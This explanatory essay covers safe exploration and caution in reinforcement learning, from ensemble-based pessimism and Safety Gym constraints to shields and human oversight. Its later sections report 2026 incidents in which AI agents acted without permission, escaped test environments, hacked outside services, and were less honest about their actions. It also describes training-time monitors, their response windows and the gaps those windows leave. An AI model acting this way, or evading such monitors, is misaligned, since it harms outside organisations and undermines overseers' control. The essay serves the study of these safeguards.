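An agent that keeps guessing "shirt" has a 30% chance of making 20 mistakes. If it tries the labels in order instead, it makes one mistake when the picture shows a coat and two when it shows a dress. This process of elimination is the best possible policy, but it requires the agent to remember its earlier guesses. For an agent without memory and with no limit on guesses, Ghosh and colleagues show that it should choose each label with a probability proportional to the square root of the chance that the label is right. Here, that gives 52% for "shirt", 28% for "coat" and 20% for "dress".

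None of the four strategies makes a mistake on a picture whose label the agent knows for certain, so all four earn the same reward in training. In the experiment, the agent did worse on new pictures than both a version that guessed at random after its first mistake and one that worked by elimination.

When an agent doesn't know which environment it is in, its best choice may be a cautious action that isn't the best in any one of them. Ghosh and colleagues construct an example with two equally likely worlds. One action earns 1 point per step in the first world and loses 2 in the second, another does the reverse, and staying put always earns nothing. An agent trained in just one of these worlds would learn to take the action that earns a point there. But an agent that has no memory and doesn't know which world it is in should stay put, because either of those actions loses half a point per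 step on average.

Adding randomness to the policy does not reliably solve the problem. An entropy bonus makes a policy's actions more varied even in familiar situations, whereas a good maze-solver might try random turns only in mazes unlike those it trained on.

### Training with several possible worlds

In 2021, Ghosh and colleagues proposed a rough solution, LEEP, which trains several policies on different random samples of the training levels. A combined policy assigns each action the highest probability that any of these policies gives it, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. During training, a penalty keeps the separate policies close to the combined one. The combined policy commits to an action when the separate policies agree and tries several when they disagree.

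A version of LEEP with four policies was trained on 200 levels of each of four video games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. It scored higher on new levels than a standard algorithm in three games and about the same in the fourth. After training on only 50 levels of the maze game, the standard algorithm did worse on new mazes than the random policy it had started with, but LEEP avoided this decline. LEEP's policies have no memory, so they can vary their actions but can't rule out options they have already tried.

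In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), Ni, Derman and colleagues trained agents with memory on a fixed set of records, so the agents couldn't experiment until after training. In one example, there are two slot machines, and the records cover only one, which pays out half the time. The agent trains on many imagined versions of the other machine, some better than the recorded one and some worse. When it is given the real machines, it briefly tries the unfamiliar one and then settles on whichever seems better. Most methods in this field penalise uncertain actions, and with a large enough penalty the agent never tries the unfamiliar machine.

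An agent that tries the unfamiliar machine earns slightly less if the machine turns out to be worse and much more if it turns out to be better. On 33 benchmark datasets, the researchers' method, NEUBAY, performed about as well as the leading conservative methods and set new records on seven. It did best where the recorded behaviour was poor. This shows that the agent gathers information well, but not that it avoids hazards. If an unfamiliar machine could destroy the agent, as the untried button could, the agent would hold back only if enough of the versions it imagined included that danger.

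*Beyond Markovian* (2025) makes a similar argument about language models that reason through problems. A model can earn the highest reward in training by memorising the answers, so ordinary reinforcement learning gives it no incentive to try an approach, notice that it has failed and switch to another. Such reflection can still appear, because a wrong step that the model later corrects may score as well as a right one, but reflecting earns no more reward than memorising. The paper proposes training models to succeed under uncertainty about the problem, which is again the Bayes-adaptive approach.

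### Learning which action is cautious

With the two slot machines, the agent still sees its rewards after training. Many systems learn with a reward but are deployed without one, so they can't find out from experience whether a new action was a mistake. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) studied what such agents do when they first encounter something unfamiliar.

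In their simplest task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and chooses among eleven actions. Ten name a digit and earn 1 point if correct and nothing if wrong. The eleventh always earns 0.25 points. The researchers think of it as asking for help, although the agent knows it only by its number. After training, the agent sees pictures of clothes or letters. No digit is correct for a picture of a boot, so asking for help would be the best choice.

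An ordinary agent estimates the reward for each action and chooses the action with the highest estimate. It asked for help with less than 2% of the pictures of clothes. The agent has ten digits to choose from, and a mistakenly high estimate for any one of them is enough to make it choose that digit instead of asking for help.

The researchers' method has two parts. First, it trains an *ensemble*, here 2,000 neural networks that each learn to predict rewards from the same digits. The networks start with different random weights and train on the examples in different orders. Their predictions are largely similar for familiar images but vary more for unfamiliar ones, so the variation is a rough measure of uncertainty.

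Second, it looks for a policy that does well even if the less favourable networks' estimates are right. The algorithm repeatedly draws N networks at random, picks the k that give the current policy its lowest scores, and adjusts the policy to raise the average of those k scores. Suppose four networks estimate the value of calling the boot a 5 at 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0. The average is 0.45, so a 4-of-4 policy would give this answer rather than ask for help. A 2-of-4 policy uses only the two lowest estimates, which average 0.05, so it would ask for help.

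The table shows how often the agents asked for help. The researchers either computed one policy for a whole set of images or planned separately for each image.

| Images | Ordinary agents | 1-of-20 policy for the whole set | 1-of-20 policy for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes | About 2% | 29% | 89% |
| Letters | About 1% | At most 6% | 68% |

Planning for each image separately makes the agent more cautious because the algorithm can pick the networks that are most pessimistic about that image. When it plans for a whole set, it picks the networks with the lowest overall scores, which may be optimistic about some images. Most of the letters that the 1-of-20 policy didn't ask for help with, such as *o* and *s*, looked like digits. The extra caution did little harm on familiar digits. Every policy classified at least 96.9% of them correctly, and even the most cautious asked for help with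 fewer than 2%.

### Caution without an obvious safe action

Because a designer could have told the agent that the eleventh action was safe, Mohammedalamen and colleagues removed it in their next task and made the stakes depend on the digit. Naming digit a earns a + 1 points if correct and loses (a + 2)/9 if wrong. A 0 therefore earns 1 point or loses 0.22, while a 9 earns 10 points or loses 1.22. Random guessing averages −0.1 points whichever digit is named, but a wrong answer loses less when the digit is low. When shown pictures of clothes, the cautious policies named lower digits than the ordinary agents did.

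The researchers then restored the help action but made it safe only when a signal was on. Asking for help earned 0.05 points when the signal was on and lost 1.22 when it was off. On unfamiliar images, the cautious policies asked for help much more often than the ordinary agents when the signal was on. When it was off, they never asked and named low digits instead.

Their last task was a driving game on a small grid. The car earns 1 point for each square it moves forward and loses 2 for each square off the road. If it hits an obstacle, it loses points equal to twice its speed. During training, obstacles appeared only beside the road. In the test, they also appeared on it. Ordinary agents almost always drove at full speed in the test, because driving that way on the road had earned high rewards in training and had never led to a collision there. Some networks in the ensemble predicted that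 hitting an obstacle on the road would be as bad as hitting one beside it. The cautious policies took these predictions into account, so they drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles.

The agents learned this caution only when they had enough training examples. In a version of the first task with noisy rewards, the researchers trained the networks on only 1% of the digits. Making the policy more pessimistic did not lead it to ask for help, because the networks had not seen enough examples to learn that the eleventh action reliably gave a reward. With 10% of the digits, pessimism did make the agent cautious.

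In these experiments, the researchers built in an aversion to uncertainty, and the agents learned which actions were cautious and when to use them. The pessimistic objective resembles Cohen and Hutter's, but these agents have no mentor and must find the safe action themselves. Maximising expected reward did not make the ordinary agents cautious, which counts against the first view, but this was partly because they were overconfident. An agent that gave each digit a 10% chance of being the right label for a boot would expect 0.1 points from any answer and 0.25 from asking, so it would ask even with no aversion to risk.

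The method allows for uncertainty about rewards, but it assumes that the agent can already predict what its actions will physically do. A self-driving car that has never driven on snow hasn't learned how far it will slide when it brakes. The algorithm also has to calculate the value of its policy exactly, which limits it to small problems.

### When nobody is watching

The 2026 follow-up, Mohammedalamen and Bowling's *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, used a simulated robot that waters house plants. The robot could observe its rewards only some of the time, even during training. It earned 1 point for watering a dry plant, lost 1 for watering a wet one, and lost 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. These rewards counted whether or not the robot saw them, just as a plant benefits from water when its owner is away.

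In the first experiment, the robot could give up 0.2 points at any step to see its reward. A robot that learned to predict rewards soon stopped looking and came close to the best possible score. A robot that treated unseen rewards as zero never stopped, because it counted a watered plant as 0.8 points if it looked and nothing if it didn't. The successful robot's early looks came from its learning algorithm, which explored by ε-greedy random actions, and not from working out in advance how much it would gain by looking.

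Next, the robot could see its rewards only in the left half of a room. It learned to water plants there and correctly generalised this to the right half. Then the researchers added cacti to the right half, where the robot lost a point for watering one but never saw the penalty. It generalised to the cacti too, watering them about as often as the other plants, although they looked different to its sensors.

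In the last experiment, the robot could see what happened when it watered ordinary plants and cacti, but it also met new kinds of plant in the unobserved half. Mohammedalamen and Bowling compared an ordinary robot, which used one network to predict rewards, with cautious robots, which used an ensemble of 500 networks. The table gives the approximate number of waterings per episode, including those for the new plant that the ordinary robot watered most.

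| Plant | One network | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plants, rewards visible | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Ordinary plants, rewards hidden | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| New plant | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The new plant's sensor code was the exact opposite of a cactus's. The researchers suggest that the ordinary robot treated it as a "super-plant" because it had learned that watering cacti was bad. The robot's behaviour varied a lot between runs, with a confidence interval from 0.8 to 8.0 waterings.

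The cautious robots watered the new plant much less and the ordinary plants slightly more. Pessimism may not explain all of this, because averaging many networks often gives better predictions than using one, and the 1-of-10 robot did barely better than the less pessimistic 5-of-10 robot. A comparison with a 10-of-10 robot would help separate the effects of pessimism and averaging. Watering less is also only a guess about what is safe. If the new plant needed water, the cautious robot would let it dry out and never receive the reward that could correct its mistake.

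### Exploring for the wrong goal

The plant-watering robot had a wrong estimate of the reward for watering a cactus. A more general mistake is to learn the wrong goal. Hubinger illustrated this with an agent that trains to reach the end of small mazes, where a green arrow always marks the end. It then enters a larger maze where the arrow is somewhere else. The agent might fail to find its way, or it might go to the end as its designers intended, but Hubinger was most worried that it would navigate skilfully to the arrow.

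An agent that wants to reach the arrow has reason to explore the larger maze, because exploring helps it find a route. Hubinger calls this *capability exploration*. *Objective exploration* would mean finding out whether it should be looking for the arrow or the end of the maze, for example by trying both. The agent has no reason to do that, because it values information only for reaching the arrow, and learning that its designers prefer the end would not help.

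Better exploration could therefore help an agent pursue a mistaken goal more effectively without correcting the goal. This limits the first view, because the care that follows from maximising reward serves whatever goal the agent has learned. An agent heading for the arrow will avoid holes that would stop it from getting there, but it has no reason to avoid harm that matters only to its designers.

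### The coin at the end of the level

Experiments have confirmed that agents can learn the wrong goal while keeping their skills. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin earned 10 points and was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. While pursuing this wrong goal, they still moved competently past the dangers they had trained on.

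Langosco and colleagues also built a maze, based on Hubinger's idea, in which a mouse looks for cheese. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and afterwards the mouse went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. In another maze, they trained the agent to reach a yellow line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had given it no way to tell whether the colour or the shape mattered.

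A third game rewarded the agent for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it tried to collect the key icons that showed how many keys it had.

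More varied training can help. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents ignored it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. In the maze, however, the mouse kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area. Designers also have to know which features to separate. They could vary the coin's position because they already suspected that the agent might confuse the coin with the end of the level. That suspicion is a form of the outside knowledge that the third view calls for.

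These results support Hubinger's claim that skills can generalise when goals do not, but they don't directly test his claim about exploration. The agents' networks had no memory, and the agents received no reward to learn from during the tests, so an agent could have touched the coin to explore whether it was the goal without learning anything that would change its later behaviour. Testing the exploration claim would require an agent that can gather information about its goal and remember it.

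### Uncertainty about the goal

Shah replied that an agent uncertain about its objective would explore that objective for the same reason it explores anything else. Researchers study this idea in *assistance games*, an approach whose best-known advocate is the AI researcher Stuart Russell. In these games, an agent tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing at the start what they are. It can learn about them by watching the person or by asking, which helps it earn more reward.

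Suppose an agent in Hubinger's maze earns 10 points for reaching the right place and none for reaching the wrong one. It can ask a person which place is right, but it loses 1 point for asking. The person always answers correctly.

| Agent's belief that the arrow is right | Expected return without asking | Expected return after asking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 9 |
| 70% | 7 | 9 |
| 90% | 9 | 9 |
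| 95% | 9.5 | 9 |
| 100% | 10 | 9 |

The agent asks a person about the goal when it is less than 90% sure that the goal is the arrow. If it is 95% sure, it goes straight to the arrow, and it gets nothing if its designers wanted it to reach the end of the maze. Asking is also less useful when the person makes mistakes. If the person's answers are right only 80% of the time, an agent that is 70% sure expects 7 points whether it asks or not.

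The shopping assistant was in a similar position, since the customer's wish decided which answer earned the point. Asking is worthwhile when an agent is uncertain what a person wants, but training can still move the agent away from asking, as it did with this assistant.

An agent that is uncertain about its goal can sometimes hedge without asking what the goal is. In CoinRun, an agent that considered the coin and the end of the level equally likely to be the goal could often pick up the coin on its way. This is another case of the epistemic POMDP, with uncertainty about the reward. The training levels fit both goals, but ordinary training produced an agent that acted as though only one were possible.

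### Obtaining and checking that uncertainty

Shah said his reply held only if the agent had a well-specified probability distribution over possible objectives. Without one, he said, there is no proper way to explore objectives, just as there is none to explore an environment without a prior. Hubinger agreed in principle but thought this left most of the problem unsolved. He thought it wasn't obvious what such an agent would look like, how to train one or how to verify that training had succeeded. He was also unsure what the right distribution over objectives was and how an agent should learn it.

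The later experiments partly show how to get such an agent. An ensemble of reward networks is a rough distribution over objectives, and agents that planned for each network's objective separately asked for help with most pictures of clothes. But an ensemble captures uncertainty only where its networks disagree. If nearly all of them learned that the right-hand end of a CoinRun level earned the points, the agent would be confidently wrong, like the tiger agent with the bad prior.

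*CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, describes an attempt to correct the agent's goal after the original training. The agent kept learning on levels where the coin had moved, without any information about rewards there, and the paper reports that it then pursued the coin. A designer may therefore be able to correct a mistaken goal without labelling every new situation, if the agent can practise in situations where the possible goals call for different actions. In the maze, that would mean letting the agent practise in mazes with the arrow in the wrong place before it had to act in one that mattered.

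Even in a small game, it is difficult to verify what goal an agent has learned. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with two parts, an *actor* that chose the moves and a *critic* that estimated how much reward would follow. They used the critic to find out what the agent had learned to value. Its estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, and a coin did not noticeably change them. This could be taken to mean that the agent's goal was to reach the wall, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it got that far.

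## How much harm is done while learning, and what reduces it?

The CoinRun agents moved competently past enemies and obstacles, but only after long training in which a fatal jump simply started another level. Testing the finished policy doesn't count the mistakes made during training, which may cause most of the harm when an agent learns in the physical world. OpenAI built Safety Gym, the robot tasks that prompted Hubinger's post, partly to count such mistakes.

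### Counting unsafe steps

Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes three simulated robots: a simple one that turns and moves on a flat surface, a car with two driven wheels, and a four-legged robot called Doggo. Each has to reach a goal, press a highlighted button or push a box to a target. In the harder versions, it must also avoid danger areas, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons or moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes every episode, so the robot can't memorise a safe path.

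At each step, the environment returns a reward, which measures progress on the task, and a separate *cost*, which is 1 if the robot is doing something unsafe and 0 if it isn't. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps, no matter what the robot hits. Safety Gym therefore measures repeated, survivable mistakes and has no equivalent of the fatal button or the door to Hell.

Ray and colleagues recommend judging a training run by its *cost rate*, the total cost over all of training divided by the total number of steps. Suppose two algorithms each train for 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps and end with policies that take no unsafe steps. One has 100 unsafe steps per episode for the first 1,000 episodes, and the other for the first 5,000. The final policies would test the same, but the cost rates are 0.01 and 0.05. The cost rate can still hide a dangerous start if the run is very long, and a run that swings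 between safe and dangerous behaviour can have the same rate as a steady one.

The researchers set a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode, or 0.025 per step. The two simpler robots trained for 10 million steps, so a run that met the limit on average could still contain 250,000 unsafe steps. Doggo trained for 100 million steps, so its run could contain 2.5 million. That many unsafe steps are tolerable in a simulator, but a factory would not accept them, even though the run counts as safe under the limit.

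### The size of the penalty

The simplest way to make a robot avoid harm is to subtract points for it. Suppose the delivery robot earns 1 point per parcel and can deliver ten parcels in a shift at full speed, bumping into furniture four times on average. At a fraction v of full speed, it delivers 10v parcels and has 4v² bumps. If each bump deducts λ (lambda) points, its expected return is

10v − 4λv²

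The best speed is 1.25/λ, or full speed if that comes to more than 1.

| Penalty per bump | Best speed | Parcels per shift | Bumps per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 50% | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 25% | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 12.5% | 1.25 | 0.06 |

If the owner will accept one bump per shift, the right penalty is 2.5. But to work that out, the designer must know how bumps increase with speed, which the robot has yet to learn. The same penalty also leads to different numbers of bumps in different buildings. In a quieter building with half as many bumps at every speed, a robot with a penalty of 2.5 drives at full speed and has two bumps per shift, twice what the owner allows. In a building with twice as many bumps at every speed as the original, it slows to a quarter of full speed and has half a bump per shift.

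Ray and colleagues argue that a designer can't work out and check, before training, what penalty will give the desired level of safety. A penalty that is too small produces unsafe behaviour, and one that is too large may stop the agent from learning anything, because of the beginner's trap. For example, an untrained robot wandering about at full speed might bump into things four times for every parcel it delivers. If a parcel earns 1 point and a bump loses 2.5, the robot scores −9 for each delivery, so it first learns to stand still.

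Even a perfectly chosen penalty determines only which policy is best at the end of training. The robot still has to bump into things to learn how large the penalty is.

### A limit instead of a penalty

The designer can instead state the limit and let the training procedure find the penalty. In *constrained* reinforcement learning, the agent maximises its expected return Jᵣ while keeping its expected cost J꜀ at or below a limit d. A common method combines the two in one expression:

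L = Jᵣ − λ(J꜀ − d)

Training adjusts the policy to increase L, and adjusts λ, now called a *Lagrange multiplier*, to decrease it. A simple rule for the multiplier is

new λ = old λ + η(J꜀ − d), but never less than zero

Here η (eta) is a step size. The penalty rises while the robot exceeds the limit and falls while the robot is below it. With a limit of one bump per shift, η = 0.5 and a starting penalty of zero, and assuming for simplicity that the robot finds the best speed after each adjustment, training goes as follows:

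| Update | Penalty per bump | Speed | Bumps per shift | Bumps above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 83% | 2.78 | 1.78 |
| 3 | 2.39 | 52% | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 2.44 | 51% | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Eventually | 2.5 | 50% | 1 | 0 |

The multiplier reaches the right penalty even if nobody specifies how bumps depend on speed, but it rises only when the agent exceeds the limit. Each update raises it by 0.5 for every bump per shift above the limit, so going from 0 to 2.5 takes a total excess of five bumps per shift, summed over the updates. If each update uses 30 shifts, that is 150 bumps above the limit. In general, the total excess per shift is the required penalty minus the multiplier's starting value, divided by η.

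A larger η reduces the excess but makes the penalty overshoot. With η = 2, the penalty jumps to 6 after one update, and the robot slows to 21% of full speed before gradually recovering. The designer could also start with a high penalty and let it fall, but an untrained robot might then learn to stand still.

Ray and colleagues compared this method with two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, whose rewards contained no information about costs. They also tested CPO, an earlier constrained algorithm that recalculates the penalty from scratch at every update. The table gives averages over the 18 environments with dangers, relative to PPO.

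| Algorithm | Return | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate over all training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The multiplier removed at least 97% of the excess cost from the final policies, but only about three quarters of the unsafe steps during training. Part of that gap arises because the training measure, cost rate, also counts unsafe steps within the limit. The researchers ran each algorithm only three times per environment and tuned the settings by hand, so the ranking of the algorithms is less certain than the overall pattern.

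The unconstrained agents earned more reward by acting unsafely. This is weak evidence against the first view, since their reward didn't account for the harm, but it does show that an agent can become skilled at a task without becoming careful.

CPO kept most of the reward but removed only about 40% of the excess cost. The robots trained with a multiplier stayed much closer to the limit but lost most of the reward. TRPO with a multiplier earned 51% of PPO's return where dangers were sparse and 15% where they were dense. Doggo could learn to walk and reach its goals without a constraint, but with a multiplier it stayed close to the limit and earned between 0% and 5% of PPO's return.

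Ray and colleagues attribute much of the remaining harm to how these algorithms learn. An algorithm that learns only from fresh experience has to keep having accidents to keep learning about them. They therefore saw more promise in methods that store old experience or learn a model of the environment.

*GUARD* (2023) extended Safety Gym with a wider range of tasks and algorithms, but benchmarks since Safety Gym have not always kept the emphasis on training. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that much benchmark work compares algorithms by the return and cost of the final policy. By that measure, the two algorithms with cost rates of 0.01 and 0.05 would tie.

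A constraint also needs a correct cost function, and critics object that designers can misspecify one just as they can a reward. Ray and colleagues reply that people can teach a cost function by example, as they can a reward, and that a rule such as "do not strike a human" stays valid when the task changes. In the thread where Aray commented, Hubinger regarded constraints as part of the objective in a slightly different form. He thought they counted as safe exploration only to the extent that they restrain exploration across episodes. The multiplier restrains it poorly at first, when the agent has learned least.

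### Blocking the action

In the same thread, Shah pointed out that existing methods prevent accidents by using the engineer's knowledge to guide training. The clearest example is a *shield*, a program that checks each action before the robot takes it and blocks any that could do harm. Unlike a multiplier, a shield works from the first episode, while the policy is still close to random. Building one requires knowing which actions are dangerous, but not how to do the task.

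Neither the robot nor the shield can detect what is behind the wall at the blind corner, so the shield has to estimate risk from the robot's belief. It might, for example, block any move with more than a 5% chance of a collision.

| What the robot has observed | Chance that someone is there | May it roll on? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | No |
| Footsteps | 47% | No |
| Silence after listening | 2.4% | Yes |

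With the shield, the robot has to listen before it can use the short route. This requirement matters most when the reward leaves out the harm. Suppose a collision loses only the parcel and listening deducts half a point. Without the shield, the robot averages 9 points by taking the short route without listening and 8.6 by listening first, so it doesn't listen. With the shield, it can average 8.6 points by listening first or get 6 by using the other corridor, so blocking the hazardous action makes gathering information worthwhile without an exploration bonus.

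Over 1,000 deliveries, an unshielded robot that always rolls on has about 100 collisions. The shielded one has about 20, because the microphone misses one person in five. A limit that sounds strict for one action can still permit a lot of harm over many actions. A shield that allowed no risk would prevent every collision, but because the microphone can miss people, the robot would have to take the long way every time unless it had another way to check the corner with certainty.

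The shield also depends on the accuracy of its model. If its designers believed that somebody was behind the corner one time in a hundred, it would let the robot continue without listening, and all 100 collisions would happen. Some methods replace a blocked action with the nearest one they predict to be safe. Ray and colleagues warn that these methods can be sensitive to how the designer represents the actions, since "nearest" might mean a slightly lower speed or a slightly sharper turn.

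Shah doubted that any existing method improved exploration from the agent's point of view. The robot behind a shield may never learn why the shield stops it. Like the car that trained with a supervisor at the brake, it may be careless without the shield, so the designer has to keep the shield after training or test the policy without it.

### A person who intervenes

When nobody can write the rules for a shield, a person can block unsafe actions instead. Ray and colleagues cite 2017 work by William Saunders and co-authors, who used human interventions to override an agent's unsafe actions and counted how often it reached an undesired state. The person has to recognise danger in time but doesn't have to describe it in advance. Cohen and Hutter warned that recognising danger can be harder than behaving safely oneself.

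Labour is the main obstacle to having a person check every action. At one decision per second, checking the 10 million steps of a Safety Gym run with one of the simpler robots would take about 2,800 hours, well over a year of full-time work. Checking the 100 million steps of a run with Doggo, a more complex robot, would take about 14 years.

A designer can reduce the work by training a second program to imitate the person's decisions and then letting it take over. If the person watches the first 1% of the run, the work falls to 28 hours. But a danger that arises once in a million steps has about a 10% chance of appearing in those hours, and can be expected about ten times in the rest of the run. The second program learns to block common dangers, but it may miss rare ones that did not arise while the person was watching.

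### Practising where mistakes do no harm

Most successful reinforcement learning avoids causing harm during learning by training in simulation. The designer has to isolate the simulation from the real world and reproduce that world accurately, including its dangers. In 2019, Ray and colleagues expected simulation to become harder as agents took on work involving people or very complicated systems, and predicted that more training would move into the real world.

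Learning from records also avoids harm from the learner's mistakes during training, because the policy changes without acting. But the records have to contain the dangers the policy must learn to avoid. The driving policy trained on copied examples failed behind a braking car for much the same reason. If 1,000 recorded trips include no collisions, we can be 95% confident only that the collision rate is below about 0.3% per trip. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 robots each making ten trips a day could have 30 collisions a day.

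Training in simulation or on recorded data keeps an agent's mistakes out of the real world, but the care it learns may not work there. Even containing the mistakes has proved difficult for language-model agents that write and run software, because their "simulation" is a computer that may be connected to others.

### Acting without permission

Like a robot, an agent working on somebody's files or accounts can do damage, in its case by deleting, sending or publishing something it had no permission to touch. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. Its persistence helped it with difficult problems but also gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited use by staff, it failed in ways the existing tests had not detected, and OpenAI withdrew access.

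Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned the observed failures into new tests and took steps to make the model less likely to act without permission. It also began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more visibility and control. OpenAI found that improving the model's results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in actual use. This is the developer's own account, and the extra monitoring makes it hard to know how much the training contributed on its own.

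The care in such a model is at least partly a target of its training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that, for its most capable models, the company is improving its reward models, which score behaviour in training, to better detect and discourage unsafe actions. It is also adding training on behaviour that could cause harm when a model interacts with outside systems. Reward models also penalise unsafe actions, but with learned scores instead of a fixed number. Like the fixed penalty, they discourage only the behaviour they detect.

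Further development does not always make a model more careful. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, after internal tests. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the newer model was less honest about what it had done, would push ahead without asking the user, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe (quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). Her remarks don't establish what caused the decline, but they fit Hubinger's worry that an agent may become better at pursuing a task without taking its designers' other concerns into account.

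Some smaller cases have the same pattern. In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected behaviour, all of which occurred during training or evaluation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. In one, a model put a file of research data on the internet without permission so that it could cite the file as a source for its answer, but the citation failed. OpenAI cautioned that the reports describe individual cases and don't show how common such behaviour is.

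### Agents that reached real systems

In the best-known case, which began in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI says this happened during an evaluation of the models' ability to exploit software weaknesses, though some news reports place it in training. OpenAI (2026) also says the test did not give the models direct internet access, and that one of them was a research prototype never intended for release. The company's later technical report adds that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

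eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed similar failures, in which advanced models accessed real organisations during evaluations.

In a second OpenAI incident, in September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and query a public chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that the model was in a training run. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. By late October, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That figure comes from a broad review of the models' activity, so it doesn't measure harm from training alone.

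An evaluation normally leaves the policy unchanged, so harm done during it results from earlier learning. That harm still shows what the same policy might do in a training environment with a similar gap. Training carries a further danger, because if breaking out raises the agent's score, the learning algorithm will make that behaviour more likely, as it would any other successful move.

The chatbot incident also shows that an agent can be careful in one sense and not the other. The chatbot gathered information by consulting an outside source, and someone who saw only its final answer might think it thorough. But to consult that source, it crossed a boundary that its designers had set to prevent harm. Rewarding it more for finding things out would not have corrected this, and might have made it worse.

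We cannot tell from these incidents how often agents behave this way, because the published accounts don't give the number of comparable runs without an incident. They do show that an agent's mistakes can cause harm even when it is put in a test environment.

### What developers now require during training

Before 2026, OpenAI's safety rules dealt mostly with release. Its *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards before deployment for any model with "High" capability in a dangerous area. Only a model that reached the "Critical" level also needed safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it.

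In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It introduced stronger isolation for programs that run model-written code, and designed the network so that a single breach would not give access to the internet.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at or above the capability of its Sol model. Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

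In this arrangement, programs do most of the watching and a person intervenes. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing being monitored, far less than human review of every step would require. But if both stages take their full time, an agent has an hour to act. This kind of monitor limits how long harm continues, while a shield would have to block the first harmful action.

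In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The documentation would be based on the *safety case* used in aviation and nuclear power, an organised argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and expects matching those industries to be hard, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

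The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines, several of which correspond to the methods already tried on robots:

- Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and check the training tasks for openings to do so.
- They should test the sandboxes, and every service a model could touch, by having earlier versions of the model attack them.
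- A live monitor should alert somebody and automatically pause a run before it leads to harm.
- Records of what agents did should be tamper-proof, so that investigators can rely on them.

Another guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If the reasoning affected the reward, training could teach the model to keep its intentions out of its reasoning, and monitors would lose one of their best sources of evidence. Because a penalty can weaken a monitor in this way, developers can't assume that adding one safeguard will leave the others as effective.

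The guidelines are OpenAI's proposals for its own kind of work. The United States government published a broader set on 16 October, described in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Under these ten voluntary practices, operators give an agent access only to what its task needs, allow network connections only to approved destinations, and have a shutdown policy that also covers failed monitors. They start or resume training only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. They may use AI agents to attack the safeguards, but only where an agent that exceeds its task could not harm critical systems. Without that condition, the search for gaps would itself be dangerous exploration.

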